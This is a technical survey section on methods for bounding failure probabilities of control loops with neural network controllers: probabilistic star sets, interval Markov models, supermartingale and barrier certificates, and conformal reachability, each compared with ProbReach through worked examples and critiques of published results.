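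## Other ways to bound failure probabilities of loops with neural networks

ProbReach's formal engine cannot practically handle fresh noise at every step, such as gusts of wind or camera noise. There are several other methods for loops with neural networks, and most of them can handle such noise.

### Probabilistic star sets

Tran and colleagues introduced probabilistic star sets, or ProbStars, in 2023. The method uses the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, defines a ProbStar as the set of points

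x = c + Vα, with Cα ≤ d

Here c is a fixed centre, V and C are matrices, and α is a list of normally distributed random variables restricted to values where Cα ≤ d. A linear layer changes only c and V. A ReLU neuron whose input can be either positive or negative splits the star in two and adds an inequality to each part. The unsafe region adds more inequalities at the end, and the failure probability is the probability that α satisfies all the inequalities.

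Suppose x is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, one step of the loop turns it into 1.5x − ReLU(x − 1), and values of 1.6 or more are unsafe. The ReLU splits the values of x into two sets, called stars. If x is below 1, the next value is 1.5x, which is below 1.5 and so safe. If x is 1 or more, the next value is 0.5x + 1, which is unsafe when x is at least 1.2, so the failure probability is 0.159. Another step could produce more stars.

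As in ProbReach, the randomness comes in at the start. The method can follow a whole loop this way if the controlled machine is also linear and moves in discrete steps. In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues apply it to a cruise control system whose controller has five layers of 20 neurons. They do not state how many state variables the system has. Their tool took 29 seconds to cover 50 steps and returned 0.9512 as both the lower and upper bound on the probability that the system meets its requirement.

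We can probably learn little about the controller from the reported probability of 0.9512. It is the same for 10, 20, 30 and 50 steps, and a competing method found that every run in the tested set meets the requirement with a margin. It also equals the probability that four independent normal variables all stay within 2.5 standard deviations of their means. The tool therefore seems to have reported the probability of the tested set itself. If so, the failure probability under the full normal distribution is between 0 and 0.0488.

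The number of stars can grow very quickly. The exact version of the method produced 376,352 output sets in 1,287 seconds for one aircraft collision-avoidance network tested on its own. A faster version that drops improbable sets took 228 seconds, but it only showed that the failure probability was between 0.0000039 and 0.054.

The results of the "exact" version also need some caution. It gave a failure probability of 0.00000907 for this network, while Tran and colleagues report 0.0000004 from ten million random samples. That means they saw four failures, when about 91 would be expected if the exact result were right, so chance cannot explain the difference. Either the two calculations used different input distributions or one of them is wrong.

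Tran's cruise-control results contain another inconsistency. They concern the probability that, at some point in the first T steps, the cars come too close and stay too close for the next five steps. The interval for this probability is 0.01902 to 0.01907 for T = 20 but 0.0121 to 0.0125 for T = 30. An episode that begins in the first 20 steps also begins in the first 30, so the probability cannot be lower for T = 30 unless something else changed between the two calculations.

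Other methods compute guaranteed probabilities for a neural network outside a loop. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) splits the input space much as ProbReach splits parameter boxes. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples near the safety boundary to decide where to split, and prioritizes the most probable pieces.

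Such results concern a single output. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes similar methods that bound the probability of one unsafe action. Even if that probability is at most 0.001 at every step, regardless of what happened in earlier steps, the probability of at least one unsafe action in 100 steps can be almost 0.1.

### Interval Markov models

A Markov model has a finite number of states and a probability of moving between each pair of them. Dividing a control loop's state space into cells and treating each cell as a state turns the loop into such a model. The probability of moving to another cell depends on where the system is in its current cell, so an interval Markov model gives a range for each probability.

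*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) describes how to compute these ranges when the noise distribution is known. The method divides the noise into pieces and, for each piece, encloses every state the system can reach from a given cell. If the enclosure lies entirely inside the target cell, the piece's probability counts towards both the lower and upper bounds. If the enclosure only partly overlaps the target, the probability counts towards the upper bound alone. ProbReach counts the probabilities of parameter boxes in the same way, but here the counting applies to a single step.

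For example, suppose the next state is 0.5x + w, where x is in the cell from 0 to 1 and the noise w is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. To bound the probability that the next state is at least 0.4, we can split the range of w into four equal pieces. Only the piece from 0.5 to 1 always gives such a state, and only the piece from −1 to −0.5 never does, so the probability is between 0.25 and 0.75. The true probability ranges from 0.3 to 0.55 across the cell, and smaller pieces would bring the bounds closer to that range.

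A model checker then works through the steps, computing a lower bound from the worst probabilities that the ranges allow and an upper bound from the best. This gives a proved interval for each starting cell, which can cover unlimited time. Fresh noise adds no dimensions, because the same ranges apply at every step. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing each of six variables into 20 parts produces 64 million cells.

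The ranges can also allow behaviour that the real system cannot show. In an example from Gracia and Lahijanian, the noise is divided into five equally likely pieces, one of which always takes the system to one of two cells. Together, these cells therefore have a probability of at least 0.2. An ordinary interval model bounds the probability of each cell separately, so it allows both to be 0. Gracia and Lahijanian's alternative fixes the probability of each piece and leaves open only which of the reachable cells it leads to. They prove that this gives tighter guarantees for the same division into cells. Their test cases include a vehicle and a building with up to four heated rooms, but no neural network.

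Bacci and Parker applied finite Markov models to neural controllers in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their follow-up, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), extends the approach to controllers that choose their actions at random.

The more recent *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) studies a system with a camera. The system is the mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. One network estimates the car's position from a noisy image, and another chooses whether to push left, push right or do nothing. The paper does not report the size of either network. It divides the state space, made up of the car's position and velocity, into 1,008 cells.

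Peper and colleagues measure how image noise affects the position estimate, because no formula describes it. They place the car in each cell, take 100 noisy images and use Clopper–Pearson intervals to bound the probability of each estimation error. Building the model took about 300 seconds. From position 0.2 and velocity 0.07, the car reaches the goal at 0.45 within 200 steps with a probability of at least 0.9991.

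This start is easy, because under the benchmark's standard equations a car with that position and velocity passes 0.45 in four steps even if it pushes the wrong way every time. From the other start for which Peper and colleagues give a bound, it takes three steps. The true probability is 1 in both cases, whatever the networks do, so these bounds are not evidence that the controller is good.

The guarantee is also weaker than a proof because it depends on a confidence level. The published algorithm adjusts that level for the number of possible errors in one cell but not for the number of cells. The algorithm also computes the car's next position only from the corners of each cell, so if the controller outputs a different action in the middle of a cell, the car could go somewhere the model does not include.

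Cell size can matter as much as the controller. In a simpler test without a neural network, reducing the cells' sides from 1 to 0.5 raised the guaranteed probability of success from 0.036 to 0.9998. *DARSY* (2026) builds interval models from sampled transitions of systems with unknown dynamics, and its lower bounds increase strongly with the number of samples per cell. The tool designs its own control policy instead of checking an existing neural network.

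### Supermartingale and barrier certificates

A certificate can bound the failure probability without following the system from cell to cell. It is a function V that assigns a number to every state and meets four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most s at the start.
- V is at least 1 everywhere in the unsafe region.
- From any state outside the unsafe region, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than its current value.

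The probability of ever reaching the unsafe region is then at most s. If we follow V along a random run and freeze its value when the run enters the unsafe region, its expected value starts at no more than s and never rises, so it is still at most s after n steps. The value is at least 1 for every run that has entered the unsafe region and at least 0 for every other run, so the expected value is at least the probability of having entered. That probability is therefore at most s. This holds for every n, so the bound holds for unlimited time.

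Suppose a machine doubles its distance x from a resting point at each step, and a controller with one ReLU neuron subtracts ReLU(x). A random disturbance then multiplies the result by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. For positive x, the expected next value is x. If the machine starts at 1 and distances of 10 or more are unsafe, V = x/10 meets all four conditions with s = 0.1, so the machine has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching an unsafe distance.

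This bound is fairly tight. A run that enters the unsafe region does so at a distance below 15, where V is less than 1.5, and in all other runs V shrinks towards 0. The true probability must therefore be above 0.1/1.5, or about 0.067. Other valid certificates can give much looser bounds. For example, the function √(x/10) also meets the conditions, but it gives a limit of only 0.316.

Sometimes no certificate can give a useful bound for unlimited time. For example, the vehicle in gusty wind drifts by a new random amount at each step, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and will eventually leave its lane. A certificate for a fixed number of steps can allow the expected value of V to rise by up to c per step. The probability of failure within n steps is then at most s + cn, where s is the starting value of V. Take V = x²/900, where x is the sideways distance in centimetres and the edge of the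 lane is at 30. V starts at 0 and its expected value rises by 1/900 per step, so the probability that the vehicle leaves its lane within 100 steps is at most 0.111.

The true probability is at most 0.0054, about one twentieth of that. A certificate that also depends on the time can do better. With t as the number of steps taken so far, the function

V(x, t) = e^(0.045·(100 − t)) · cosh(0.3x)/cosh(9)

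has an expected value that stays constant from step to step. It starts at 0.022, which lowers the bound by a factor of five. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) searches for certificates that change with time in systems with polynomial dynamics, and chooses the one that gives the best bound. It covers both limited and unlimited time.

Few loops have a certificate that one can write by hand. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes the usual alternative, which builds on work by Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues. A neural network is trained as the certificate, and a checker looks for states that violate the conditions. These are added to the training data, and the process repeats until the checker proves that none are left. The result depends only on the final check being correct, not on how well the training worked.

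The certificates in that work also prove that the system reaches a target. They require the expected value of V to fall by at least a fixed amount per step until the run reaches the target or the unsafe region. Since V cannot be negative, this decline cannot continue forever, so the run reaches the target first with probability at least 1 − s.

The checker has to cover every state, including those between the points used for training. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) lists three ways to do this: a solver for logical formulas, repeated splitting of the state space, or a grid together with a limit on how fast the functions can change. A delta-complete solver fits the first option well, because if it returns "unsat" when searching for a violating state, no such state exists. All three methods need a lot of computation when there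 are many state variables, but the number of steps does not affect the amount.

Certificates also exist for noise that changes at every instant. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a controller and its certificate together for stochastic differential equations. The certificate guarantees that the system reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/β. The failure limit is therefore s = 1/β, so a 99% guarantee needs β = 100.

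Gracia and Lahijanian consider barrier certificates more conservative than Markov models. The example of the vehicle in gusty wind shows how large the gap can be when the certificate fits poorly. A certificate also gives only an upper bound on the failure probability. If that bound is too high, the user cannot tell whether the controller is dangerous or the certificate is bad.

### Conformal reachability

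Conformal methods need only recorded runs, not equations for the machine or the network. Suppose an engineer predicts the path of a robot and records 999 independent runs. The engineer scores each run, for example by its largest distance from the predicted path, then sorts the scores and draws a tube around that path with the 990th smallest score as its radius.

A new run from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it stays inside the tube with probability at least 990/1,000, or 99%. If the tube does not touch the unsafe region, the failure probability is at most 1%. The argument works for any distribution and for a network of any size.

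The 99% is an average over all the sets of 999 runs that the engineer might have recorded. With continuous scores, the true probability of staying inside the tube is below 99% for about 46% of these sets. A more careful statement is that, with more than 99% confidence, the tube contains at least 98% of new runs. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) gives guarantees of this kind. It fits a linear model to recorded data, uses further data to bound the model's prediction errors, and computes which states the system can reach.

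Fan, Qin and Deshmukh (2020) used conformal regression to predict how well a system with learned components meets a requirement for different parameter values. More recent work focuses on the shape of the reachable region. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) uses one set of samples to choose the proportions of a box and a second to choose its size. A box fits badly when several quantities vary together, because it includes combinations that rarely occur. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) addresses this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most.

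A tube is useful when the engineer does not yet know which regions will be unsafe, since the same tube can be checked against many regions. If there is only one unsafe region, counting failures gives a stronger result. With no failures in 999 runs, the failure probability is at most 0.3% at 95% confidence, even if the tube touches the unsafe region. Neither method suits very rare failures. A tube from N runs cannot guarantee a failure probability below 1/(N + 1), so guaranteeing a limit of one in a million takes about a million runs.

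### How the methods compare with ProbReach

Certificates and Markov models can also treat a parameter that stays fixed during a run as another state variable. A certificate then bounds the failure probability by the average starting value of V over the parameter's distribution. If nothing else is random, the best certificate is 1 for parameter values in the goal set and 0 for all others, and its average is exactly the reachability probability. Finding that certificate is the same problem as finding the goal set, which is what ProbReach does.

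In the table, the examples for certificates, conformal reachability and the formal engine are hand calculations. The other three are published results.

| Method | What is random | What it returns | Main assumptions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbReach, formal engine | A few parameters, fixed during a run | Proved interval | Exact model and distribution; limited time and jumps | One tanh neuron: 0.0077 to 0.0079 after ten splits |
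| ProbReach, statistical engine | Any number of parameters, including one for each noisy reading | Confidence interval | Exact model; independent draws; limited time and jumps | Artificial pancreas without a network: 0.207 to 0.217, 50 hours |
| Probabilistic star sets | Starting state or network input | Exact value or interval, up to numerical error | Normal distribution with its tails cut off; piecewise linear network; linear machine; fixed number of steps | Cruise control, five layers of 20 neurons: 0.9512 for success, 29 seconds |
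| Interval Markov models | Fresh noise at each step | Proved interval, or a bound with a confidence level if the model comes from samples | Few state variables; known noise or enough samples | Mountain car, two state variables: at least 0.9991 for success, 300 seconds to build the model |
| Supermartingale and barrier certificates | Fresh noise at each step or instant | Proved upper limit on failure, sometimes for unlimited time | Known dynamics and noise; a certificate that passes the check at every state | Vehicle in gusty wind, no network: at most 0.022 in 100 steps |
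| Conformal reachability | Anything that varies between recorded runs | Region that contains a new run with a stated probability | New runs follow the same distribution as the recorded ones | 999 runs: a tube that contains a new run with probability 0.99 |
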